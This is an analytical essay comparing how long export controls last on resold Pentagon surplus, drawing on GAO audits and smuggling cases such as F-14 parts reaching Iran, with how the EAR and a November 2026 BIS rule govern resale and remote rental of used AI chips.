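More than forty countries, including the United States and Russia, coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes a text on surplus military equipment that members adopted in 2000. The text recommends first that surplus remain under the same export controls as new equipment, and second that countries have safeguards against the illicit resale and export of surplus that has been transferred domestically.

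The text also covers theft from storage and enforcement of the rules. Demilitarised equipment that could be restored to military use should stay under strict controls, almost always the same ones that apply to new equipment.

American law clearly follows the first practice. It is harder to judge whether the first-buyer limit is consistent with the second, because the text does not name particular safeguards. A certificate from the first buyer might be enough, or a country might decide to vet every later owner. The text does not commit countries to keeping a record of later owners.

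The commitment is loose. The members described the practices as ones they "actually followed or aspired to", without saying which they already followed. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, the surplus practices are non-binding and the group is a voluntary association with no formal way to enforce compliance. The practices are still on the Wassenaar Arrangement's current list, *Best Practices & Guidelines*.

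The practices apply to items "designed for military use", which leaves out most AI chips. The Pentagon's procedure covers any property on the Commerce Control List that the Department sells, whether or not it was designed for military use.

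## What audits and prosecutions found about surplus reaching barred buyers

The second premise of the argument from surplus arms is that lasting control status, together with checks at the sale, limits diversion. To settle whether this is true, we would need to know how much controlled surplus has reached barred buyers and how much would have reached them if the status had ended at the sale. Nobody knows the first amount, and no study measures the second. Auditors have, however, shown several times how easily a barred buyer could have obtained controlled surplus.

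In the late 1990s the Pentagon was disposing of about $20 billion of property a year, valued at its original cost, and demilitarizing less than 5 per cent of it. These figures come from the Defense Science Board's *Control of Military Excess and Surplus Materiel* (1998). The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, took briefings from the FBI, the CIA and other agencies and learned that none of them tracked how much surplus was reaching hostile buyers. Customs was inspecting less than 0.01 per cent of outbound shipments, so its seizures gave little idea of the total. The board still rated leakage from the Pentagon's disposal yards as low, but it called its ratings subjective.

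A Senate committee held hearings on the careless disposal of surplus military equipment in 1972, and some 25 years later Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that "nothing has really changed", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Demilitarization of Significant Military Equipment* (2006).

### Wrong codes and mixed lots

Between November 2005 and June 2006, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the system by posing as private citizens on the website where a contractor sold Pentagon surplus. They bid on items that the Pentagon should have destroyed or kept from unvetted buyers, and paid $914 for goods that had originally cost $461,427, according to GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006).

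In one purchase, the investigators paid $65 for a time selector unit that had cost the Pentagon $343,695. The unit keeps the clocks of military computers and positioning systems accurate. It carried DEMIL code D, which requires total destruction, but the contractor sold it under code B, which at that time let a buyer receive a military item intact after signing an end-use certificate.

Other items got through in mixed lots. A lot of 609 items, mostly tents, canteens and other field gear, included three ceramic body-armour plates of a type that troops in Iraq were then wearing. A lot of 591 electronic items included 82 microcircuits with code D, some for the F-14 fighter. The advertisement listed only 12 of the microcircuits.

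GAO also found that the Pentagon had wrongly released 2,669 sensitive items to at least 79 buyers in 216 sales. That count doesn't measure how many items went abroad, and many of the buyers may have been collectors. The undercover purchases don't give a failure rate either, because the investigators looked for auctions that seemed improper.

In a follow-up that came closer to measuring a rate, GAO compared the stock numbers of about 10.25 million items on the site with the Pentagon's files of codes from September 2006 to March 2007. GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) reports that the contractor sold 295 items needing demilitarization in September, or about one in every 2,000 items tested that month. GAO found no such sales in the next six months.

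In the meantime, the Pentagon had moved the handling of mixed lots to four sites, where staff inspected everything by hand. A new contract rewarded the sales company for spotting controlled items before a sale and penalized it for selling them. The disposal service reported removing 1.3 million sensitive pieces from the system between August 2006 and March 2007.

GAO took the Pentagon's codes as correct, so its test would have missed a missile part that a specialist had coded as harmless. GAO also could not check about a tenth of the items against the files, because they had no valid stock number. Still, the drop from 295 to none is the best evidence that anything in the surplus system works. Because the law on lasting control status did not change between September and October 2006, the drop is evidence for inspection before the sale.

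### False identities

Coding an item correctly doesn't keep it from the wrong person if that person can pass the buyer's check. GAO's investigator used an invented name to apply for purchases that needed an end-use certificate. An official told him that his details matched no records and that he had no credit history. He gave a plausible story and a forged utility bill, and the official approved him. Later applications were approved based on the information already on file.

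He used this approval to buy two radar test sets for the Walleye, a guided missile. Their code, B, allowed the Pentagon to sell them intact to an approved buyer. The only safeguard before the sale was the check on the buyer, which failed.

In June 2006 other GAO investigators posed as employees of a defence contractor and visited two surplus warehouses on the East Coast. They left with about $1.1 million of equipment, including two launcher mounts for shoulder-fired missiles. Warehouse staff helped them load the van. Only a manager at the company they were impersonating noticed. The manager had been watching the company's orders for surplus, saw some that did not look like its own, and telephoned the investigators after they had gone.

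Eleven years later, GAO used a similar trick to fool the programme that gives surplus to police forces. It invented a federal law-enforcement agency, built it a website and applied to join. When officials asked what law had set the agency up, the investigators sent them a fictitious one, and nobody phoned to check. According to GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017), the fake agency obtained more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated pipe bombs that a buyer could make dangerous with parts from ordinary shops. Staff at two of the three collection sites did not ask the investigator for identification, and one site handed over 51 infrared illuminators instead of the 48 ordered.

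By that time the Defense Department had carried out 22 of the 24 recommendations GAO had made over the previous 15 years. The 2017 test shows that a forged identity could get through even with most of those recommendations in place. It involved a single applicant to a programme that serves only law-enforcement agencies, so it doesn't show how often a fraud would succeed or whether any real smuggler had tried. After GAO briefed the DLA on the result, DLA officials visited 13 of the federal agencies in the programme.

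### Theft

Later cases suggest that theft was a larger source of leakage than the Defense Science Board's panel thought. The panel considered it minor, but had no data and relied on conversations with depot staff. From January 2007 to March 2008, GAO investigators bought a dozen sensitive military items online, mostly on eBay and Craigslist. Kutz (2008), in *Internet Sales*, told Congress that many of them were stolen. One set of body armour had come from an Air Force base in North Dakota, and the seller, an Air Force reservist, knew it was government property.

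Ronald Wiseman, who worked for the Pentagon's surplus service in the Middle East, pleaded guilty to stealing surplus military Humvees and selling them to a customer in Saudi Arabia. *Iran Buys Surplus U.S. Military Hardware*, a January 2007 Associated Press investigation carried by CBS News, reports his case.

The total is hard to estimate because official figures mix theft with other losses. The Pentagon reported $466 million of lost, damaged and missing surplus for fiscal years 2002 to 2004, including five guided-missile warheads. GAO noted that wind and rain had ruined some surplus left outdoors.

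Theft bypasses both the DEMIL code and the end-use certificate. Much of what GAO bought online had probably never been surplus, since soldiers were selling equipment the military had issued to them. Those sales show that controlled goods have a market, but they are weak evidence about how well the Pentagon disposes of property.

### Resales that nobody vets

Arif Ali Durrani, a Pakistani arms broker, went to prison in the United States in the 1980s for illegally exporting American missile parts to Iran. After his release he bought Chinook helicopter engine parts from an American company that had bought them at a Pentagon surplus sale. Customs investigators told the Associated Press that the parts reached Iran through Malaysia. A court sentenced him to just over 12 years in prison for this and other exports.

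A background check would have immediately revealed Durrani's earlier conviction. Even today, though, he would generally not face one, because checks are limited to the first buyer and he was the second. His is the only case in the CBS News account in which investigators said surplus had reached Iran.

In 1998, a Defense Science Board panel recommended that the Pentagon stay responsible for controlled items from "birth to death", whoever owned them, and that Congress make it illegal for private people to own significant military equipment. Today's procedure falls well short of both recommendations.

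One of GAO's internet purchases is a rare example of how export controls that survive resale might affect a second-hand seller. A man in Illinois was selling Kevlar helmets on eBay and said he had bought them lawfully from the Pentagon's surplus site. He wrote in his advertisement that the helmet could not leave the country. Bidders in Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Thailand still won some of his auctions, but he told investigators that he cancelled those sales.

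If the seller was telling the truth, he turned foreign buyers away because of the rule attached to the helmet, years after the Pentagon had lost track of it, which is how premise 2 is supposed to work. But this rests on his word to federal investigators, and GAO did not check whether he or any other seller had shipped anything abroad. Kutz described the exercise as a "snapshot".

### The F-14 parts

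Iran bought F-14 Tomcat fighters from the United States in the 1970s, when the two countries were allies. It later needed spare parts that it could not lawfully buy, and by 2007 it was the only country still flying the aircraft. Stephen Bogni, the head of arms-export investigations at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, estimated that Iran could make only about 15 per cent of the parts itself.

The smuggling of F-14 parts began well before the Navy retired the aircraft. In 1985 prosecutors charged five men with conspiring to steal parts from the Navy and sell them for shipment to Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cracks Ring Sending Stolen F-14 Parts to Iran* reported that the ring had earned an estimated $5 million in two years, and that investigators did not know how much equipment had reached Iran before they started watching the ring.

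In December 2000, customs agents raided a warehouse in Bakersfield, California, belonging to Multicore, a company that prosecutors called a front for Iran. They found fighter and missile components, including F-14 parts from Pentagon surplus sales. Two of Multicore's officers went to prison, and the surplus parts went back to the Pentagon, which sold them again. In 2005, agents investigating another suspected Iranian front found the same parts, with the customs evidence labels still on them, and seized them again.

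Other cases involved F-14 parts whose origin is less clear. In 2003 undercover agents caught a man in Florida trying to buy about $750,000 worth of parts and export them to the Iranian military through countries including Italy. The Department of Justice accused a man named Humayun of exporting parts for F-14s and other aircraft to Malaysia eleven times between 2004 and 2006.

When the Navy retired its last F-14 Tomcats, the Pentagon was left with about 76,000 parts. Fred Baillie, a senior DLA official, told the Associated Press that about 60 per cent were general hardware, such as nuts and bolts, which anyone could buy. About 10,000 were unique to the F-14, and the Pentagon would destroy them. It was still studying another 23,000 that had both military and commercial uses. Asked why the Pentagon would sell any of the parts, Baillie said it also had to be a good steward of taxpayers' money.

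That position lasted about ten days after the story appeared. On 26 January 2007 the DLA stopped all sales and donations of F-14 parts and reserved them for the armed forces, according to DVIDS, a military news service. The Arms Control Association attributes the decision to the press investigation, while the Los Angeles Times' *Parts sale sparked seizure of F-14s* mentions pressure from Congress.

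In February, despite the stop, the contractor sold about 1,400 parts that would fit an F-14 because the disposal service had not properly updated the list its computers used for screening. The DLA later said it had recovered all but two. GAO was more cautious, noting that some customers denied receiving their parts.

In March 2007 federal agents went further and seized whole F-14s from private owners, on the ground that the military should never have sold them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Pentagon legal theory supports such recoveries. The Pentagon regards demilitarization as a condition of sale, so a buyer who receives a weapon that was never demilitarized does not own it and cannot pass on ownership. This theory gives the government more power than ITAR does, because ITAR lets a private owner keep a fighter in a hangar in California indefinitely.

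Congress then made the stop permanent. The *Stop Arming Iran Act* (2007) proposed to forbid the Defense Department to sell F-14 parts. The Senate passed a version of it in October 2007 as part of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Provision Blocking Sale of F-14 Parts to Iran Passes Senate* (2007). The ban became law on 28 January 2008 in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008* (2008).

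The surplus route closed mainly because the Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts and destroyed the sensitive ones in 2007 and 2008, rather than because the parts were under ITAR. The controlled parts in Multicore's warehouse were under ITAR when the Pentagon first sold them, when customs seized them and when the Pentagon sold them again, yet they reached two suspected Iranian fronts in a row. Nobody measured the flow to Iran before or after the Pentagon's decision, so the size of its effect is unknown.

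Destruction also came too late for parts already in private hands. In October 2007, nine months after the Pentagon had stopped its sales, GAO bought a new F-14 antenna with code D on eBay from a dealer in Colorado. The dealer said he had bought it from a man near Denver whose name he could not remember. Export law was nearly the only remaining barrier to the sale of such parts to an Iranian buyer.

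The two measures also partly depend on each other, since being on the Munitions List is part of the reason an item is shredded.

The Defense Science Board's panel had argued for destroying items whenever there was doubt. Buyers of usable surplus paid about 2 per cent of its original cost, so items wrongly sold for $16 million would originally have cost about $800 million. An adversary who obtained them would save that much in development, and the United States would have to spend about as much again to counter the new threat. The total loss would be about a hundred times the income from the sales.

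That arithmetic assumes that everything sold by mistake reaches an adversary. By the panel's other figures, destruction pays for itself only if more than about 1% of it, by value, does, and the panel had no data on the actual share. The assumption is reasonable for F-14 parts, which only one foreign air force could use, but much less so for canteens or radios. A company with used H100s to sell would find the conclusion hard to accept either way, because destroying the chips would also destroy their resale value.

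In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill to give three surplus F-14s to a space museum in Huntsville, Alabama. The text, in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), states that the aircraft have no combat capability and that ITAR still applies to them. As a stronger safeguard, it bars the museum from transferring any of the aircraft without the Navy's approval and returns ownership to the United States if the museum does so.

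### What prosecutors could do with the lasting status

The Pentagon helped put people in prison, and Baillie argued that the arrests showed "that the process is working", since customs officers are supposed to check exports. This is a weak defence of selling the same parts twice, but a better argument for keeping export controls on parts after they are sold. If control had ended at the sale, some of these exports would have been lawful, and customs would have had no reason to stop them.

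State Metal Industries, a New Jersey company, bought guidance parts for the Sparrow missile from Pentagon surplus in 2003 and sold them to a firm partly owned by the Chinese government. Inspectors found nearly 200 pieces at a New Jersey port. The company pleaded guilty to an export violation, and a court fined it $250,000. The Iranian cases are less useful as evidence, because shipping the parts to Iran would have broken the American trade embargo even if they had not been military.

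Export controls still apply when the Pentagon makes a mistake in selling an item. Burns (2007), an export lawyer, pointed out that a buyer could still go to jail for exporting a Munitions List item that the Pentagon had sold without an end-use certificate. The 2,669 items that GAO traced in 2006 remained controlled even though somebody had mislabelled them. However, an official label with the wrong code would help a defendant argue that the violation was not wilful.

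This backstop works only when somebody notices the export. Before customs caught the Suns in 1999, their company had shipped hundreds of containers of American military technology to China over about five years, much of it from Pentagon surplus sales. Court records therefore give only a minimum for diversion, because they omit smugglers who were never caught. They also omit dealers who considered an illegal sale and decided against it.

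To measure the deterrent effect, a researcher would need to compare surplus that kept its ITAR status when sold with similar surplus that lost it. That is difficult because every item on the Munitions List keeps its status. The nearest substitute would be to follow a sample of lawfully sold items through several owners to see where they ended up, which GAO's audits did not do.

Recent audits cover other parts of the system. GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025) examines surplus that the Pentagon transfers to foreign partners and continues to monitor after delivery. GAO's month-by-month count of wrongly sold items ended in March 2007, when a buyer with a certificate could still buy some Munitions List items intact under code B. The Pentagon now reduces code B items to scrap before an ordinary sale, so the old audits probably overstate what a smuggler could buy from it today.

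## Does a resold AI chip stay under export control?

A used H100, like a surplus gunsight, stays under American export control however many times it is resold, but the licence rules for its next sale are much less stable. Sending the gunsight abroad nearly always requires a licence. A broker in Texas could send the H100 to an ordinary German company without one, and until 19 November 2026 could also send it to an ordinary company in Singapore without one.

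### Why a chip from Taiwan falls under American rules

An H100 in a Virginia data centre is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, and that ground for control ends when the chip leaves the country. Control based on American origin continues after export, but it covers few AI chips. NVIDIA designs its processors in California, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and American design does not by itself give a chip American origin. Many H100s have gone from a factory in Asia to a data centre in Asia without entering the United States.

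For these chips BIS relies on the **foreign direct product rule**, which extends the EAR to certain goods that foreign factories produce with American technology. The version for AI chips, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, has a product test and a destination test.

To pass the product test, a chip must be powerful enough for entry 3A090 or a related entry. It must also be the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a plant whose major equipment is the product of such technology. Engineers lay out nearly every advanced processor with American design software, and TSMC's production lines include American machines, so in practice almost any chip that is powerful enough passes.

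The destination test determines whether control lasts. Until January 2025 it covered certain countries, plus companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Taiwanese-made H100 shipped from Germany to a Polish university could therefore have been outside the EAR, and a later sale to Vietnam could have brought it back under the regulations. BIS extended the test to the whole world in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it has now rescinded most of it. But it kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

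So a resold H100 stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but that depends on one paragraph in a regulation that BIS can rewrite.

### A licence duty that depends on the next buyer

Every time a chip is transferred outside the United States, the seller has to check the destination, recipient and use against the rules in force that day. The current owner may need a licence in 2027 even if the original exporter didn't need one in 2024.

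Some destinations require a licence whoever the buyer is. They include China, Russia, Vietnam and much of the Middle East.

For other destinations, the licence requirement can depend on who owns the buyer. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo. This includes the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The list's entry for China also covers Hong Kong. BIS introduced this rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026).

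A second-hand seller can check a delivery address in a minute. Finding the buyer's ultimate parent company is harder, because there may be several holding companies between the two.

### The rule of November 2026

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect without waiting for comments, which BIS accepts until 19 January 2027.

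According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will presumably still have to interpret the rule when resellers ask about it.

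Under the rule, sellers need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. BIS regards the five as having a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

The licence requirement does not apply if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. This exclusion depends on the buyer, so each resale must qualify separately. An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy used servers from a Malaysian company without a licence, but it would need one to sell them back.

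The rule also adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which applies worldwide and can require a licence to export AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country. A licence is needed if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there. BIS will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, are exempt.

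Section 744.24 also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data centre has only European customers when its chips arrive, but two years later starts supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must then get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The duty also remains if the chips are built into a foreign-made machine, because the section works much like ITAR's see-through rule.

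### How many chips are "significant"

BIS defines a significant amount of computing power as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore supply its Chinese customers with at most 757 H100s without reaching the threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* provides a rough check on the per-chip figure. It equates an earlier quota of 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each.

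AI servers usually hold eight chips each, so 758 chips would fill 95 servers. A server of H200s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, so together they could draw nearly a megawatt. That is a lot of equipment for a small reseller, but xAI's Colossus had almost 200 times that number of H100s in June 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
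| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

Three racks of 72 GB300s exceed the threshold, but a data centre filled with second-hand A100s could rent more than two thousand of them to Chinese companies and stay below it.

The threshold applies to the computing power the data centre supplies, and the size of the sale does not matter. A broker therefore needs a licence to sell even one used server if they know it will go into a data centre already over the threshold.

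An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, those that share resources and balance work as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also urges the industry to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how it adds sites together.

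### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose NVIDIA sells chips to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which ships them to China without a licence. The reseller has broken the law, but NVIDIA has not unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The same standard protects server manufacturers. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply small resellers around the world, so manufacturers often know very little about the final sale.

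The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who is reluctant to say what the goods are for or who gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag must ask more questions. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding information that would be awkward to have.

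How far genuine ignorance protects a seller depends on the rule. The licence requirement for Singapore applies whatever the seller knows, and BIS can fine a seller who shipped there without a licence even if the seller had never heard of the rule. Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's customers, so an honest seller who has made proper enquiries has a defence. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, as it does under ITAR.

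An earlier owner's export violation can also affect later buyers of a used chip. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids dealing in an item while knowing that somebody has violated the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. Dealing includes buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing the item. No licence exception applies to this prohibition.

Suppose a smuggler takes a server to Hong Kong and it then passes through three companies. The third company does not violate General Prohibition Ten if it knows nothing of the smuggling. If it does know, it breaks the law by running the server or even storing it. If it finds out a year after the purchase, it can tell BIS and ask for permission to keep using or storing the server, but it may not do either until BIS agrees.

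The prohibition leaves a smuggled chip with something like the "legal cloud on title" that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid for Lexmark's cartridges. The company may own the server under local law but have no lawful way to use it under American law.

Foreign resellers are liable too. Avellar and Grunewald quote the American government as saying that "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without the Justice Department, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition. Neither is much of a threat to a reseller in Shenzhen who has no American assets and never travels. BIS can also add such a reseller to the Entity List, which cuts them off from lawful suppliers, but they can still buy from smugglers.

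Investigators have trouble tracing chips through a foreign company because they need access to its records and perhaps a visit to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal agreements between governments. They would therefore use checks of export documents mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to barred customers.

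### The dispute over earlier deployments

It can be hard to tell whether a used chip was involved in a past violation, because officials and lawyers disagree about what the rules required before the May guidance and the November rule.

Part of the confusion comes from how BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to supply chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as a control on particular end users. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

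BIS's May 2026 guidance said that the duty still applied and had never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reported that lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relying on a Bloomberg report, said Trump administration officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap.

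BIS made a concession that, until further notice, "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance. Those activities closely match those listed in General Prohibition Ten. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), reads the concession as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence.

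BIS's non-enforcement policy offers the second-hand trade limited protection. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and warns resellers not to treat the policy as a blanket safe harbour. The policy also covers only data centre operators, not brokers who buy chips from them, so an operator might be free to sell servers that a well-informed broker is not free to buy.

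The November rule added a disagreement about rented chips. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American export controls did not bar data centres from giving customers in restricted countries remote access before November 2026.

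BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", and points out that exporters already need a licence for chips "for" companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable.

Much may depend on how the word "for" is read. If a Malaysian company imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant, although the tenant never owned or touched them. The company could answer that it was the buyer and user of the hardware, and that BIS had twice declined to regulate its service, renting out computing power. But an opinion that this service is not an export does not settle whether the earlier shipment of the chips needed a licence.

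Data centres that were already over the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue the service. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This sanction is odd because, if continuing without a licence were an ordinary violation, BIS could fine the operator and would hardly need to threaten its future supplies. Perhaps the drafters doubted that continuing an existing service counts as a new transfer.

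The answer matters to whoever eventually buys those 2,000 chips, even though the hardware is the same either way. If BIS is right about "for", the original shipment was unlawful, and General Prohibition Ten applies to any buyer who knows the facts. If the Malaysian company is right, the chips' history includes no violation.

### Four sales and a rental

Take 100 used servers, each with eight H100s. Together they have a TPP of about 12.7 million, slightly over the threshold in section 744.24.

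An American cloud company in Virginia sells all 100 chips to a broker in Texas. The sale needs no licence, because nothing leaves the United States. This would be true even if the broker were the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, since BIS applies its headquarters test only to destinations outside the country. The EAR also does not require the broker to sign anything like the Pentagon's end-use certificate. The main limit is General Prohibition Ten, under which the cloud company may not go ahead with the sale if the broker mentions a customer in Shenzhen and has no licence.

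The broker then sells the servers to a company in Singapore, which is an export. In October 2026 the broker could have shipped them without a licence, provided it first checked that the buyer had no Chinese parent and planned no prohibited use. Now the sale needs a licence unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is American and the broker reports the sale.

Even if the data centre has an American parent, the broker must also consider section 744.24, to which that exclusion does not apply. If the broker knows that the Singaporean data centre will rent all 800 chips to Chinese companies, the sale needs a licence regardless of who owns the data centre. If the broker makes reasonable enquiries and learns of no such plan, but the data centre decides a year later to rent the chips to Chinese companies, the data centre must apply for a licence.

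In the third sale, one Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur sells the same number of servers to another. The chips came straight from Asian factories in 2024 and have never been in the United States. Neither company has an American owner, employee or bank account. The servers are still subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, so the sale is an in-country transfer that has needed a US licence since November. The seller may not know this, because the servers needed no licence when they arrived and its paperwork may not mention one.

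BIS would probably never hear of such a sale unless the seller applied for a licence or somebody reported it. But the Malaysian seller has a reason to comply that a smuggler lacks, because a company that wants to buy new NVIDIA chips next year needs to stay off the Entity List.

In the fourth sale, a company in China that imported H200s under a BIS licence wants to sell them to another company there. This is also an in-country transfer, and the seller needs a new licence because the original does not cover the new user. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased BIS's treatment of some direct exports to China but kept a presumption of denial for transfers within the country, so the importer has almost no lawful way to resell its chips there.

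If smugglers had brought in the chips, General Prohibition Ten would also bar a buyer who knew this from using them. American law is strictest on a sale between two companies in Shenzhen, but it is probably also hardest to enforce there, because American officials can do little about such a sale whether or not the chips were smuggled.

Finally, a Malaysian owner keeps its 100 servers in the same racks and rents them to a Chinese company that trains AI models. Before November the owner could rely on the opinions of 2009 and 2014, at least for the rental itself. Now the change of use requires a licence, because 800 H100s exceed the threshold. If the owner rents out only 90 servers, or 720 chips, it stays below the threshold and needs no licence under section 744.24, as long as it has no linked sites serving similar customers. It also doesn't need one to rent out all 100 if the customer uses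 them only to recommend videos or shoes.

The rule has not made renting an export. BIS still holds its old position on cloud computing, though Wiley considers it materially narrower, and section 744.24 controls what owners do with chips outside the United States. The same rental from a data centre in Virginia would seem to fall outside that section, because the chips are not exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote access itself under export-control law. Latham & Watkins prepared clients for it in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

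### How ITAR compares

The first premise of the argument from surplus arms already holds for AI chips, because resale does not end control under either ITAR or the EAR. Under both, a sale inside the United States generally needs no licence, but a foreign owner may need permission to sell even if they have never dealt with an American. A law that only gave chips a lasting controlled status, like that of a gunsight under ITAR, would therefore add little to the EAR.

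Under ITAR, the holder of a gunsight abroad can assume that any transfer needs approval unless an exemption applies. Under the EAR, the holder of an H100 has to check who ultimately owns the buyer, what the buyer's customers will use the chip for, and whether the rules have changed recently. The EAR therefore burden fewer harmless sales, but an honest reseller can more easily make a mistake in applying them.

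ITAR status is also harder to remove than BIS controls, because the State Department must notify Congress first. BIS changed the licence rules for every used H100 in Malaysia on the day it published the November rule, and it could narrow the foreign direct product rule just as quickly.

The EAR now go further than the surplus system needed to, in that they can cover who uses a chip as well as who receives it. The Pentagon checks who receives surplus items because something like a gunsight is useful only to the person holding it. A Chinese company can train a model remotely on chips in Kuala Lumpur, so even a perfect record of who owned those chips would not show who was using them.

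## When control ends: destruction, age and changes to the lists

A sale does not end control under ITAR or the EAR, but other events can. Control can end when an item is destroyed or altered so much that it no longer fits its entry on the control list. It can also end when the item is old enough to qualify for an exemption for old equipment. Or the government can rewrite the entry, for example by raising a performance threshold, and release thousands of unaltered items from control.

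Unlike destruction, which is permanent and works on one object at a time, a change to the list affects every copy of a product on the same day, including those sold years earlier, and the government can reverse it.

The government can also make licences easier to get, as BIS did for some AI chips in January 2026. The item is still controlled, because it stays on the list and the seller still has to apply for a licence.

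### Destruction

Parts of the same rifle can have different Pentagon DEMIL codes. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Demilitarization Coding Tables and Figures* (2023), the barrel, bolt, trigger and hammer of a semi-automatic rifle have code D, so staff must destroy them. The iron sights, sling swivels and bayonet have code A, so the Pentagon can sell them intact without an end-use certificate. Labels and manuals for machine guns also have code D if they contain technical data.

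The Department of Defense's 2015 policy forbids staff to transfer property as scrap if it contains usable or salvageable controlled items, including parts, firmware and software. A crushed radar cabinet with an intact controlled circuit board inside therefore cannot be transferred as scrap, even though the cabinet no longer works, because the board could be salvaged.

In rare cases even fragments stay controlled, because the material itself is on the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List. The Pentagon must then assess the scrap buyer, and a sale to a foreign company may need approval from the State or Commerce Department.

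Partial measures have sometimes left an item's status unchanged. Until 2013, ITAR's definition of military aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft and related articles*, included aircraft "described as 'demilitarized'", so a fighter was still a defence article even if its owner had removed the guns and called it demilitarized.

A shredded AI chip is no longer covered by entry 3A090, which describes integrated circuits by their performance. But there is no public standard for how thoroughly an owner must destroy a chip, or how to prove that it was destroyed. The Commerce Department's scrap test, which the Suns relied on, covers only former Munitions List items.

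If the Pentagon scrapped a server of H100s, its scrap policy would require staff to make sure no salvageable processor was left in it, whereas a cloud company scrapping the same server has no such duty.

Data centres often destroy equipment to protect their customers' data, but they can protect the data without destroying the GPUs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidelines on media sanitization are meant to make stored data unrecoverable. A company can follow them by shredding a server's drives and leave all eight GPUs in working order. A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so data protection gives the owner little reason to destroy the GPU.

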